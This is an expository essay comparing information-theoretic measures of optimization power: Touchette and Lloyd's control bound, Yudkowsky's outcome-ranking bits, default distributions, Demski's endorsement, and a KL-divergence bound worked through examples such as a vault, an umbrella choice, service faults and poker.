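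In the password example, a correct guess overwrites whatever was stored in Y, but the basic laws of physics are reversible and never destroy information. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023) tests whether the result holds under reversible dynamics, using a toy world made of one long string of bits. A lock in this world cannot copy a message onto its target, but it can swap the two. The swap needs a few extra bits in a known state, which dr s calls fuel. Afterwards, the fuel looks random to anyone who sees only those bits. There was still no limit to how much optimization one observed bit could unlock.

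Most of the information a controller needs in the toy world is knowledge of the world's rules. Suppose the world has about a billion bits, so each bit's address takes 30 bits. One kind of rule swaps two bits if two others are both 1. Writing it down takes four addresses, or 120 bits. A lock that protects a million bits needs a million such rules, or 120 million bits, which is far more than the million it protects. But if the rules follow a regular pattern, a loop that repeats one rule a million times can describe them all in about 4 × 30 + 20 = 140 bits. dr s argues that real laws of nature are like the loop, because they are the same everywhere and at all times.

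In the replies to Wentworth's question, one commenter argued that a little knowledge can have enormous effects, using the example of the Haber process, which makes ammonia for fertilizer. Knowing which catalyst to use takes few bits. Another commenter replied that this is knowledge of the laws, not of the state. The player with the reset button has the same kind of knowledge.

One suggestion in the replies was to count the information that a policy shares with the whole world, including the agent itself. But the policy is then part of the world, so this information always equals the entropy of the policy.

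### A vault

The password example seems to contradict Touchette and Lloyd's control bound. The bound limits entropy reduction, not capacity, so the example has to be restated in terms of entropy reduction before we can compare it with the bound.

Suppose a vault's state consists of a random 50-bit code and a million random bits of contents, for a total entropy of 1,000,050 bits. A player enters a 50-bit code. If it matches, the vault sets its whole state to zero, including the code, and otherwise nothing changes. A player who knows the code uses 50 bits of information and removes all 1,000,050 bits of entropy.

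The dynamics are deterministic, so the baseline depends only on how many starting states one entry can merge. Each entry sends 2^1,000,000 states to zero, one for each possible content of a vault with that code. The all-zero state also ends at zero, but counting it barely changes the logarithm. The baseline is therefore 1,000,000 bits. The excess is 1,000,050 − 1,000,000 = 50 bits, which equals the information used, so the vault meets the bound exactly.

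As with the random reset code, the baseline covers a start in which the code is certain, from which a blind player could empty the vault. From the actual start, where every code is equally likely, a blind player removes about 2⁻⁵⁰ × 1,000,000 bits, or a billionth of a bit. Knowing the code therefore lets the player remove about a million more bits from the actual start, but the excess is only 50 bits.

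The difference is clearer when a player knows only some of the code's digits and fills in the others with a fixed guess.

| Code digits known = information used (bits) | Chance of opening the vault | Entropy removed (bits) | Excess over the baseline (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2⁻⁵⁰ | 0.0000000009 | −1,000,000 |
| 30 | 2⁻²⁰ | 0.95 | −999,999 |
| 40 | 2⁻¹⁰ | 977 | −999,023 |
| 49 | 1/2 | 500,024.5 | −499,975.5 |
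| 50 | 1 | 1,000,050 | 50 |

Each extra digit a player knows roughly doubles the entropy removed but adds only 1 bit to the information used. The last digit increases the entropy removed by half a million bits. A player who knows 49 digits uses almost as much information as one who knows them all, but he fails to open the vault half the time.

Touchette and Lloyd's efficiency also gives an odd result here. They call a controller optimal when its efficiency is 1, but the player who knows the code has an efficiency of about 20,000 if the blind player in their formula has the same starting conditions as the sighted one.

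The excess also doesn't depend on how much the vault contains. With ten million bits of contents, both the information used and the excess would still be 50 bits, while the gain over a blind player with the same start would rise to about ten million. If the vault erased its contents but kept its code, the entropy would fall by one million bits and the excess would be 0. The same happened with the random reset code, which the computer did not erase either.

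The gain over a blind player with the same start is closer to how much the code helps the person using it, but the control bound does not limit that gain to the amount of information used.

### Which information?

The calculations above use the information that an action carries about the state just before it, but a sensor may gather more. A player who sees five digits but copies only the first has gathered 5 bits and used 1. Touchette and Lloyd avoid this difference by treating the sensor and the part that acts as a single device.

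Touchette and Lloyd point out that even a blind controller, which has no sensor, shares information with a system it has been controlling, because its earlier actions helped bring about the present state. In continuous time, they therefore count only the information that is new given everything the controller has already done.

Physicists who study feedback face a similar choice. In a standard example, a device measures the velocity of a tiny particle in a warm fluid and pushes against its motion, which cools the particle and turns heat into work. Physicists have proved, for several different information rates, that the device can't extract work faster than the fluid's temperature multiplied by the information rate (with information in nats and temperature in units of energy).

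The largest quantity is the information shared by the entire histories of the velocity and the measurements, which includes the effect of the pushes on later velocities. The transfer entropy is smaller because it counts only how the velocity influences the measurements. The information flow is smaller still, and counts how the particle's own motion changes the information that its current velocity shares with the current measurement. The smallest is entropy pumping, which depends on the average push at each velocity and has no agreed meaning as information.

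All four give valid limits on the same process, and they can differ widely. With an error-free sensor, the transfer entropy is infinite, but the device still extracts work at a finite rate.

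## How does counting better outcomes differ from counting entropy?

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and rationality, proposed a measure in bits that depends on a goal, unlike the quantities discussed so far.

The measure needs a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and may contain ties. It also needs a weight for each outcome. If the number of outcomes is finite, they can all have the same weight. The score depends on how much of the total weight belongs to outcomes at least as good as the one the system reached:

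outcome-ranking bits = −log₂(share of the weight on outcomes at least as good).

Suppose eight outcomes have equal weights. If a system reaches the second best, two of the eight are at least as good, so the share is 1/4 and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome scores 3 bits and the worst scores 0. Yudkowsky takes the logarithm because the shares can be extremely small. For example, someone who shuffled the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

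### Surprise without an optimizer

The weights can also be probabilities. Yudkowsky describes the score as how surprised someone would be by an outcome this good if there were no optimization processes around. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes this explicit with a default distribution p, which gives the probability of each outcome if nobody acts, or if someone takes a default action. The score of an outcome x is then

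−log₂ Σ p(y), summed over every outcome y at least as good as x.

One commenter on that essay gives the example of a robot that tidies a room. Its owner thinks that without the robot the room would be tidy with probability 1/2048. The robot tidies it and scores log₂ 2048 = 11 bits. If the owner had been more certain that the room would stay untidy, the score would have been higher.

Yudkowsky says that a high score is strong evidence that an optimizer was at work. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that the score is like a p-value, because it uses the probability of doing at least this well, whereas evidence depends on the probability of the actual outcome. If every optimizer scores at least 100 bits, an outcome that scores 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer, even though an outcome at least this good happens by chance only one time in 1,024.

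The objection is correct, but the score is still evidence of an optimizer under an assumption the commenter also states. The assumption is that an optimizer is equally likely to reach any number of bits up to some maximum. Without an optimizer, each extra bit is half as likely as the one before, so each bit of score up to that maximum doubles the odds that an optimizer was present.

A more serious difficulty is that the observer may not know the preferences. If 30 coin flips land in some random-looking order, a mind might have wanted exactly that order, which would score 30 bits. To handle this, Yudkowsky compares the lengths of descriptions. Specifying the order the mind wanted takes 30 bits, the same as listing the results, so assuming a mind doesn't shorten the description. Preferences are worth assuming only if they make the whole description of events shorter and no simpler account does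 as well. For a coin that always lands heads, "it always lands heads" is enough, without assuming that the coin has preferences.

### Entropy nobody cares about

Yudkowsky also uses the ordering to explain how optimization is possible although total entropy never falls. He imagines a switch, in an unknown position, that decides whether the world is saved or destroyed. Someone who forces it to the right position must, by the second law of thermodynamics, put one bit of entropy somewhere else, such as into a photon of waste heat. This still counts as optimization because the person cares about the switch and not about the photon.

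In a two-bit model, a switch is 0 or 1 with equal chance and a waste bit is known to be 1. Swapping their values sets the switch to 1 and moves its old random value to the waste bit. The total entropy is 1 bit before and after, so the entropy reduction is 0. If the only goal is to set the switch to 1, two of the four possible combinations are best, so counting better outcomes gives a score of 1 bit.

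If the person instead wants both bits to be 1, the swap achieves nothing, because the probability that both are 1 is 1/2 before and after it. Yudkowsky concludes more generally that if people cared as much about their waste heat as about the things they plan to change, the second law would prevent them from optimizing at all.

Entropy reduction also gives 1 bit if we track only the switch. But then we have to choose what to track separately, whereas in the ranking measure that choice follows from the preferences.

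### Eight ranked outcomes

The two measures can differ in either direction. The table uses eight equally weighted states, ranked from worst to best. All eight are equally likely at the start, except in the third row, where the system is known to start in the worst state. The last column is the average final score minus the average starting score. *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (Altair, 2023) calls the difference in score between two states "relative optimization".

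| What happens | Entropy removed (bits) | Average ranking score (bits) | Rise in ranking score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every state goes to the best | 3 | 3 | 1.91 |
| Every state goes to the worst | 3 | 0 | −1.09 |
| A known worst state goes to the best | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| The system ends in one of the best two, with equal chance | 2 | 2.5 | 1.41 |
| Each state moves up one place, and the best stays | 0.25 | 1.46 | 0.38 |
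| Nothing | 0 | 1.09 | 0 |

Entropy reduction measures only how narrow the range of final states is, so in the second row it is at its maximum for reliably producing the worst state, while the ranking score is zero.

In the third row there is no uncertainty to remove, because everyone knows the state throughout. The ranking score is still 3 bits because it compares the final state with eight equally weighted possible states, regardless of what anyone knew about the start. The score changes if the default distribution instead describes what would have happened without any action. The system would then certainly have stayed in the worst state, so the default probability of the best state is 0 and the score is infinite. If the system had a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the best state unaided, the score would be 19.9 bits. The commenter with the tidying robot notes that default probabilities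 must never be exactly 0.

In the fourth row, the remaining uncertainty between the best two states is one bit of entropy. The ranking score falls by only half a bit on average, because the system reaches the best state half the time and the score is one bit lower when it doesn't.

In the last row, a system that does nothing scores 1.09 bits because a random state is usually better than the worst one, which scores 0. The eight states score 0, 0.19, 0.42, 0.68, 1, 1.42, 2 and 3 bits, which average 1.09. With 32 states the average is 1.32 bits. With a continuous range of outcomes, the share u of the weight on outcomes at least as good as a random one is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, so the average of −log₂ u is 1/ln 2, or 1.44 bits.

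Ties lower the average score. If nobody puts the robot in the room, the room scores 11 bits one time in 2,048 and otherwise 0, which averages 0.005 bits. The average depends on the ordering, so subtracting a fixed allowance for luck doesn't work. In the introduction, Altair is uneasy about this, since it would seem natural for an average state to score 0 and for the worst to score below 0. Altair compares the score to voltage, which is meaningful only as a difference between two points. The last column of the table uses such differences, so doing nothing scores 0.

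From a uniform start, one formula accounts for all the gaps. Let N be the number of states at least as good as the final state Y. The system removes 3 − H(Y) bits of entropy, and its average score is 3 minus the average of log₂ N. The score therefore exceeds the entropy removed by

H(Y) − average of log₂ N.

This is largest when the probability of each final state is proportional to 1/N, where it reaches log₂(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8) = 1.44 bits. With a million states, the maximum is still only 3.85 bits. So a system that starts from a uniform distribution can get a high ranking score only by removing nearly as much entropy. But it can remove a lot of entropy and still get a low score, as the second row shows.

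An ordering can even rank higher-entropy states as better. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024), by Bagiński, describes a container with one gas in each half. If the ordering ranks states this way, the gases move up it as they mix. They gain few bits if all arrangements of the molecules have equal weight, because nearly all arrangements are well mixed. The mixed gas is therefore like a random draw, which scores at most 1.44 bits on average.

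Altair tried another correction in a companion piece, *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023). Some systems move up the ordering whatever state they start in, so he subtracts the average rise over all starting states and calls the result "counterfactual optimization". In the first row of the table, the average rise is 1.91 bits. A system that goes from the worst state to the best then scores 3 − 1.91 = 1.09 bits, and one that starts in the best state and stays there scores −1.91. Averaged over all starting states, every system scores 0, including one that always reaches the best state. The correction can show which starting states led to a larger rise than average, but it can't show that a system reliably optimizes.

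### How many outcomes are there?

The score also depends on how many worse outcomes are on the list. Suppose a program prints a whole number, smaller numbers count as better, and it prints 0. If it can print up to ten digits, there are 10¹⁰ possible numbers and it scores 33 bits. If it can print up to twenty, it scores 66 bits for the same printout. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that the measure depends mostly on the size of the problem space. Another, on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, pointed out that anyone could score highly by adding a huge number of outcomes in which the laws of physics break and ranking them all below the real one.

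A default distribution removes this inflation. Outcomes that break the laws of physics have a negligible default probability, so adding them to the list barely changes the score. If the printer would otherwise have printed a random number below 1,000, the program scores about 10 bits, whatever the limit on digits. The score depends on a testable claim about what the printer would have done.

The score depends on the goal as well as the system pursuing it. A commenter on the same essay imagined two identical machines, one given an easy task and the other an impossible one. The first may reach its best outcome and score many bits, while the second scores few or none. The commenter concluded that scores are comparable only between systems with the same preferences.

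Even with the same preferences, the score measures what a system achieved, not how clever it was. Another early objection was that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that he does not equate intelligence with the number of bits in any one domain, but defines it as efficient optimization across many domains.

### Two buttons

A critic in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* makes a sharper version of this complaint. In the critic's example, someone can press one of two buttons. One brings about the best possible world and the other produces a taco. Pressing the first scores far higher, although both are equally easy to press. Likewise, a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert. The critic calls the measure "behaviorist" because it counts only the outcome, not how the system got there.

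Yudkowsky answered a similar point in 2008, when a reader suggested that finding the highest peak among many hills takes a more powerful optimizer than climbing a single hill, even if both summits are equally rare. He replied that this is a question about effort, and that a problem that is hard for one mind can be trivial for another, so no single number would describe the difficulty of the problem itself. Years later, another commenter proposed using "power" for the observable effect and "effort" for the computation behind it.

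On this answer, the score admittedly doesn't measure difficulty, but difficulty sometimes affects the outcome. In *How to measure optimisation power*, a discussion from 2012, a defender of the measure argued that it already includes computing costs, since a system that spends too long calculating gets less done. *Can you make sense of Shane Legg's objection, then?*, a reply to a critic of the measure, gives the example of an AI that will be destroyed within a year unless it produces something. If it tries every possibility in turn, it will run out of time and score 0. But two programs that finish before the deadline get the same score, even if one did a million times more work.

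The person with two buttons can also be scored on plans instead of outcomes. Yudkowsky suggests this for cases where someone knows how likely each plan is to lead to each outcome and how much each outcome is worth. The score is the improbability of picking a plan with an expected value at least as high as the chosen plan's. With only two plans, the good button scores 1 bit and the taco scores 0, which fits the intuition that the choice was easy. But for most real decisions, as with the ear plugs, nobody can list every alternative.

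The critic thinks choosing the default is almost the entire problem, because you can't know that a taco is less likely in the desert than in Berkeley without already knowing what makes some things harder to get than others.

### Forgetting the driver

The default distribution is supposed to describe a world without the optimizer. Abram Demski, in *Meaning and Agency* (2023), argues that building this distribution requires knowing what to leave out. He discusses an example from Yudkowsky, in which a friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport through an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns.

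One would score the drive by comparing it with a car that turns at random at each junction. If the route has ten junctions with two choices each, and only one sequence of turns leads to the airport, then arriving scores 10 bits. The passenger can't predict the turns, but he is confident that they will lead to the airport. If we measure against his beliefs instead, and he gives arrival a probability of 99 per cent, it scores only 0.01 bits.

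The random car is therefore invented. To construct it from the passenger's beliefs, one has to remove the friend's goal and skill while keeping the car, the roads and the rule that someone turns at every junction. Demski says people can often do this, but he suspects that a general procedure would contain an "agency detector" to find the agent before its goal and skill could be removed. If so, the measure can check whether something already identified as an agent optimizes, but it can't find agents.

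Altair replied in the comments that the operation seems natural to him. When he admires a friend's competence, he imagines what a typical person would do in the same situation and measures the difference. Yudkowsky similarly argued in a 2008 essay that people tend to give no credit for a solution that looks obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee could never find it, because their comparison already assumes a basic level of intelligence. These comparisons are useful, but the score depends on which one is used. The friend scores 10 bits against a random car and may score almost nothing against a typical local driver.

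Altair also suggested comparing what happened with the average over all the ways the system could have developed. The optimizer would be part of that average, but its effect would be small if most of the other histories went less well. Demski agreed that studying the dynamics of the whole system avoids having to delete the agent. He still doubted that anyone could define the deletion in a satisfying mathematical way.

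For the tidying robot, its defender proposes a controlled experiment in which someone sets up the same messy room twice, once with the robot and once without, and records what happens. This works for anything that people can remove, and the result doesn't depend on their imagination, although it still depends on what they choose to remove. The experiment doesn't help with the tree that regrows its branches, because the tree has no separate optimizing part to remove. It also doesn't help an observer who wants to know whether anything in the room is optimizing, because it starts with someone choosing to remove the robot.

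Whether the default probabilities describe the world or only the observer's knowledge is a separate question, and the robot's score depends on it too.

Demski's own proposal doesn't need the default distribution. Suppose Alice has to choose among some options to achieve a goal, and she learns which option Bob would choose for the same goal. If she would always copy him, she "endorses" him as an optimizer for that goal. The passenger endorses the driver because, if he had to steer to the airport himself, he would take whichever turn his friend takes. The test uses Alice's actual beliefs, so she doesn't have to forget about Bob.

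Endorsement is only yes or no, so Demski adds a comparison. If Alice would follow Carol even after hearing what Bob chose, but would not follow Bob after hearing from Carol, then Carol ranks above Bob. He expected these rankings to be consistent, but a commenter found a counterexample. Alice has to guess a hidden coin. Bob and Carol have both seen it, but Bob reports it wrongly one time in four and Carol one time in a hundred. Dave knows nothing about the coin but says whether Carol's report is wrong. Alice follows Carol over Bob, and Bob over Dave. But if she hears from both Carol and Dave, she guesses the opposite of what Carol says whenever Dave says Carol is wrong, so Dave ranks above Carol. The three can't be put in a single order, so no scale in bits could represent these comparisons.

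Altair objected that children are clearly agents, yet he would not copy their decisions because he does everything more competently than they do. Demski answered that children surprise him often enough to count as agents by his definition, and that one can also judge them from the viewpoint of someone with less time, memory and data. Because this test depends on the observer's ability, a grandmaster and a beginner would reach different conclusions about the same chess player.

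### Is an ordering enough?

The ranking measure uses only the order of the outcomes, not how much better one is than another. Altair considers this correct, and in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* he uses it to distinguish optimization from agency. In his view, optimization happens whenever a system's state moves up an ordering. An agent also has a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. The agent needs these numbers to choose between actions with uncertain results.

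He illustrates this with five states, A to E, from worst to best. An agent in state C can take an action that leads to B with 30 per cent probability and D with 70 per cent, or one that leads to A with 40 per cent and E with 60 per cent. The ordering doesn't determine which action is better, because that depends on how much better E is than D and how much worse A is than B. This problem doesn't arise in natural selection, where mutations are random and some of the organisms die.

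The essay itself takes the other side. It argues that reaching the second best of three outcomes should count for more if that outcome is almost as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst. The ranking score is log₂(3/2) = 0.58 bits in both cases. The essay refers readers to Stuart Armstrong for a related discussion.

The problem gets worse when the final state is uncertain, since the score then has to be an average. Take eight prizes, from £0 to £7, that are equally likely by default. A certain £6 scores 2 bits, £7 scores 3 and £4 scores 1. A gamble with a 60 per cent chance of £7 and a 40 per cent chance of £4 therefore scores 2.2 bits, although it pays only £5.80 on average. A player could raise his score by giving up the certain £6 for this gamble, even though his expected winnings would fall. This is one of several ways the measure breaks formal requirements. Raising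 the top prize from £7 to £1,000 wouldn't change any of the scores, because the order of the prizes would stay the same.

Bagiński argues that such cases undermine the idea of measuring optimization with orderings alone. When two agents may each reach several outcomes with different probabilities, the ordering often doesn't determine which one did better. Comparing them requires a number for each outcome. If the ranking score is that number, the best agent is the one with the highest expected score, as if the scores were rewards. In the prize game, moving up from £6 to £7 adds a full bit to the score, while moving up from £0 to £1 adds 0.19 bits. These amounts depend on the default distribution, so if £7 were more common by default, it would score fewer bits, however much the player wanted it.

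Time causes a similar difficulty. An ordering only ranks states, so one can't add up or average how good they were over a period. Bagiński considers several alternatives in his essay. Judging only the final state requires someone to choose when to stop. Judging the best state along the way rewards an agent that reaches the peak once and then lets everything collapse, while judging the worst state rewards an agent that only prevents losses. Requiring that things never get worse excludes anyone who accepts a small loss now for a larger gain later. The essay also includes Altair's reply that one should never add up states over time, because only the later state matters. On this view, if someone values having had a good time earlier, the later state includes their memory of it.

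Altair's introduction also responds to the objection that the bits are really utilities, arguing that the probabilities in the formula represent what the observer expects, not what the optimizing process believes or wants. That is a fair defence for a single known outcome, where the score depends only on the order of the system's preferences, but it doesn't cover averages. If two robots each succeed some of the time and an engineer uses their average scores to decide which is the stronger optimizer, the engineer has decided how much each outcome is worth, since the robots' preferences determine only the order.

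## Can a goal be added to the control bound?

Averaging ranking scores treats them as utilities, so it may be simpler to start with a utility function. In 2021, John Wentworth found a way to write expected utility in bits, with entropy as one of the terms.

### Utility as the length of a code

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* restates Wentworth's result in base 2. Let u(y) be the utility of outcome y, and suppose there are finitely many outcomes. The utility defines a probability distribution M:

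M(y) = 2^u(y) / Z, where Z = Σ 2^u(y).

Each extra unit of utility doubles an outcome's probability under M. Taking logarithms gives u(y) = log₂ Z + log₂ M(y). If P(y) is the probability that a policy produces outcome y, the average is

E[u(Y)] = log₂ Z − C, where C = −Σ P(y) log₂ M(y).

C is the cross-entropy. It is the average number of bits someone would need to record the outcomes with a code designed for M, which gives short codewords to good outcomes and long ones to bad outcomes. Since Z does not depend on the policy, the policy with the highest expected utility is also the one with the lowest cross-entropy. Cross-entropy splits into two parts:

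C = H(Y) + D(P‖M).

The first part is the entropy of the outcomes, which the control bound is about. The second is the KL divergence from the policy's outcomes to M, which depends on the goal. The table uses three outcomes with utilities 0, 1 and 2, so M gives them probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and log₂ Z is 2.81.

| Outcomes of the policy | Entropy (bits) | KL divergence to M (bits) | Cross-entropy (bits) | Expected utility |
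|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the best | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 2 |
| Always the worst | 0 | 2.81 | 2.81 | 0 |
| Each a third of the time | 1.58 | 0.22 | 1.81 | 1 |
| In the proportions of M | 1.38 | 0 | 1.38 | 1.43 |

The KL divergence distinguishes the first two policies, which entropy can't do. But the KL divergence alone would rank the last policy best, because that policy reproduces M exactly, even though its expected utility is lower than the first policy's. M is a way of encoding the utility, and a policy that maximizes utility isn't chosen to match M.

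The bits in this table depend on the arbitrary scale of the utilities. Changing the three utilities to 0, 2 and 4 leaves every choice between policies the same, but the best policy's lead over the worst grows from 2 bits to 4. Utilities come from an agent's choices between gambles, and those choices fix the numbers only up to adding a constant and multiplying by a positive factor. Comparing two policies cancels the constant but not the factor. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concludes that one policy's extra bits over another are only its extra units of expected utility, so the formula is no use for measuring optimization power.

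### Why the utility version collapses

The formula might still give a useful version of the control bound. Suppose X and Y range over the same states, so that each has a utility. Replace the entropy reduction with the gain in expected utility, E[u(Y)] − E[u(X)], and define the blind baseline as before, as the largest gain any blind policy can make from any starting distribution. It is then true that

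gain ≤ blind baseline + I(X;A).

But the bound also holds without the last term. A sighted policy's expected gain is an average over pairs of a starting state and an action, weighted by how often each pair occurs, so it can't exceed the largest gain of any single pair. A blind policy that always takes that pair's action, on a system that always starts in that pair's state, makes this largest gain every time. The baseline is therefore already at least as large as any sighted policy's expected gain.

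Suppose a lock has a random 5-digit binary code, and an open lock is worth 10 and a closed one 0. A player who sees the code gains 10, while a blind player opens the lock one time in 32 and gains 0.31 on average. The baseline, however, includes a start in which the code is certain to be 11111, from which a blind player also gains 10. The bound then limits the sighted player to 10 + 5 = 15, which is uninformative because no player can gain more than 10.

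Entropy doesn't have this problem because it isn't an average over pairs. A single known state has no entropy to remove, so no single pair can set the baseline.

The obvious repair is to compare the two players on the same start, but the additive form then fails. The player who sees the lock's code gains 9.69 more than the blind one with 5 bits of information, and would gain 969 more if the open lock were worth 1,000. Information does limit the gain on a fixed start, but in a different form. Let R be the difference between the best and worst utilities, and compare the sighted policy with its *blurred* version, a blind policy that takes the same actions with the same overall frequencies but ignores the state. Then

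gain over the blurred policy ≤ R √(I/2),

with I, the mutual information, in nats. The two policies differ only in how actions go together with states, and mutual information is the KL divergence between those two joint distributions. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, says that if two distributions are D nats apart, the probability of any event differs between them by at most √(D/2). An average utility can therefore differ by at most R times as much.

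Suppose it rains on half of all days, at random, and someone must decide whether to take an umbrella. The right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Someone who is right on 60 per cent of days, wet or dry, uses 0.02 nats of information (0.03 bits) and gains 0.1 over tossing a coin. The most they could gain with that much information is 0.1003. Someone who is always right uses a full bit, about 34 times as much information, and gains 0.5. Multiplying the utilities by ten multiplies both the gain and its limit by ten, so the bound holds at any scale. But the gain is in units of utility, so the formula doesn't give an amount of optimization in bits.

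### A theorem about goal distributions

The other part of the cross-entropy, the KL divergence, can directly replace entropy in the control bound. The proof works unchanged for moving away from any fixed distribution, not just the uniform one, so a controller with I bits of information can add at most I bits to the largest increase in divergence that a blind policy could achieve. Moving away from a distribution is an odd goal, though, and the proof does not carry over to moving towards one. Its last step uses the fact that a mixture of outcome distributions is never further from the reference distribution than its parts are on average. That inequality limits how far away a controller can get, but limiting how close it can get would require the reverse inequality.

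In 2026 a research fellow at Dovetail Research, a group working on the theory of AI safety, proved a bound for moving towards a goal. The paid ten-week fellowship is for people with strong mathematical ability and requires no experience in AI safety (Oxford Mathematical Institute, 2026). The fellow published the theorem in an online post, not a peer-reviewed paper, and declared significant help with the proofs from two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The central inequality takes little more than a page to check by hand.

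The goal is a distribution G over outcomes, which may depend on the state. The loss of a policy is the KL divergence from the goal to the outcomes the policy produces in each state, averaged over states:

L = Σ P(x) D(G(·|x) ‖ P(·|x)).

If the goal is to succeed every time, the loss is −log of the probability of success in each state, averaged over states. A policy that succeeds half the time in every state has a loss of 1 bit, and one that always succeeds has a loss of 0.

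The baseline is the loss of the blurred policy. Both policies face the same starting distribution, so nobody has to search over other starts. Following the proof gives, in nats,

L_blurred − L ≤ I + 2√(I·L) + c√(L/2),

where I is I(X;A) and c is the logarithm of 1 over the probability of the rarest state. The argument has three steps.

1. In each state, let P be the policy's distribution of outcomes and Q the blurred policy's. The difference in loss is the average of log(P/Q), weighted by the goal G. If P is used as the weight instead of G, this average becomes D(P‖Q), and a remainder is left over that depends on how far P is from G.
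2. The two policies' outcomes can't differ by more than their actions do, so the average of D(P‖Q) is at most I.
3. The blurred policy takes every action at least P(x) times as often as the real policy does in state x, so P/Q is never more than 1/P(x). This keeps the remainder under control and produces the two square-root terms.

If the policy reaches the goal exactly, L is 0, so both square roots are 0 and L_blurred ≤ I. The theorem also holds with a weaker baseline, L*, the smallest loss that any blind policy can achieve. An observer can calculate L* from the dynamics, the goal and the probabilities of the states, without seeing what the policy does.

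### The umbrella

The fellow's first example is close to the one above but adds a third action, staying at home, which always fails because the task requires going out suitably equipped. The best blind policy is to toss a coin between taking the umbrella and leaving it, and its loss is 1 bit. The table gives the least information that an observer could infer from the theorem about someone who always goes out and is right equally often on wet and dry days.

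| Days with the right equipment | Loss (bits) | Information used (bits) | Least information inferred (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| 70% | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.002 |

Touchette and Lloyd's theorem gives no positive lower bound on the information needed in any of these rows. Someone who stays at home fails in either kind of weather, which removes 1 bit of entropy without any observation, so the baseline is 1 bit. The person who is right on 99 per cent of days removes 0.92 bits, less than the baseline.

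The square-root terms weaken the inference quickly as performance drops, but they can't be left out, because in the second row the person's loss is 0.99 bits smaller than the coin-tosser's even though he used only 0.92 bits. The fellow also states, without proof, a variant with a sharper constant, to show that such a term doesn't come from careless use of Pinsker's inequality.

An observer who is free to choose the goal can get around them. He can ask for success on exactly 99 per cent of days instead of every day. The person then has a loss of 0 and the best blind policy has a loss of 0.92 bits, so the inferred information is 0.92 bits, which is all of the information.

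### A service with six faults

In a larger example, a service can fail in six ways and an operator has five repair actions. The figures below are made up.

| Fault | Probability | Actions that repair it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | A |
| 2 | 0.20 | A, B |
| 3 | 0.15 | B, C |
| 4 | 0.15 | C, D |
| 5 | 0.05 | D, E |
| 6 | 0.15 | E |

An operator who always repairs the fault has a loss of 0, so he must use at least L* bits. To find L*, the fellow uses an algorithm that starts with all actions equally likely and repeats one update:

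new P(a) = old P(a) × Σ P(x) G(y|x) P(y|x,a) / P_old(y|x),

where the sum runs over all states and outcomes. For the service, this means going through the faults in proportion to their probabilities and asking, for each successful repair, which action was probably responsible. Those shares become the new frequencies. Fault 1 always counts towards A, while fault 2 at first counts half towards A and half towards B.

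The first update gives A 40 per cent, B 17.5, C 15, D 10 and E 17.5. This reduces the loss from 1.77 bits to 1.57, and the next update reduces it to 1.55. The loss settles at 1.49 bits, with A on 50 per cent, C on 30, E on 20, and B and D unused. After t updates, the loss is at most log₂(5)/t bits above this minimum, so after a hundred updates it is within about 0.02 bits of it. Richardson and Lucy discovered the algorithm independently, Richardson for restoring images, and the fellow does not claim it as new. The algorithm requires that, for each outcome the goal calls for in a state, some action has a chance of producing it there. If no action could repair fault 6, every policy would have an infinite loss.

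The inferred 1.49 bits is the best possible figure here, because an operator who uses A for faults 1 and 2, C for 3 and 4, and E for 5 and 6 repairs everything with exactly that much information. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem allows a much weaker conclusion. The operator removes all 2.43 bits of the faults' entropy, since every fault ends in a working service. But each action fails on four faults, so a blind policy can remove 2 bits by turning four equally likely faults into the single outcome "still broken". Subtracting this baseline from 2.43 shows only that the operator needs at least 0.43 bits.

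Another operator might pick at random between the two actions whenever both would work, and he would use 1.60 bits. An observer who knows only the rules can still infer 1.49 bits. An observer who also knows how often the operator takes each action can calculate his blurred loss and infer 1.57 bits.

The difference between the two baselines matters more when there is an easy option that the policy ignores. The fellow describes a policy that labels pictures of cats and dogs, and can also defer to an existing label that is nearly always right. Suppose that label is right 99 per cent of the time. The best blind policy always defers and has a loss of 0.01 bits, so we learn almost nothing from L* about someone who looks at each picture and labels it correctly. That person's blurred version guesses at random and has a loss of 1 bit, which is the information the person used.

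The same holds for the guessing-game player who lost his whole excess when someone added a secret reset button. With 00000 as the goal, his blurred loss is 4.84 bits with or without the button, because the blurred policy uses only entries that he uses himself.

### Goals that need high entropy

The goal distribution can have high entropy. The fellow's example is a poker player who has raised with a fairly strong hand, such as a pair of nines, and faces a bigger raise from an opponent. In equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy, he should sometimes raise again, sometimes call and sometimes fold, because a player who always did the same thing would be easy to exploit.

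As a rough example, suppose the player is equally likely to hold a good hand or a poor one, and the outcome that counts is his own move. With a good hand, the equilibrium strategy is to raise 50 per cent of the time, call 40 and fold 10. With a poor hand, it is to raise 10 per cent of the time, call 20 and fold 70. (Real equilibrium frequencies depend on the exact hand and bets.) Overall, a player who follows this strategy raises 30 per cent of the time, calls 30 and folds 40, so his moves have 1.57 bits of entropy. The type of hand has only 1 bit, so entropy rises by 0.57 bits. A player who always folds reduces entropy by 1 bit, so ranking players by entropy reduction would put him first.

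The best blind policy plays the three moves 30%, 30% and 40% of the time, regardless of the hand. Its moves have the same entropy as the equilibrium player's, but its loss is 0.31 bits, which equals the amount of information the equilibrium player uses about his hand. The player who always folds has an infinite loss because he never makes two of the moves the goal requires.

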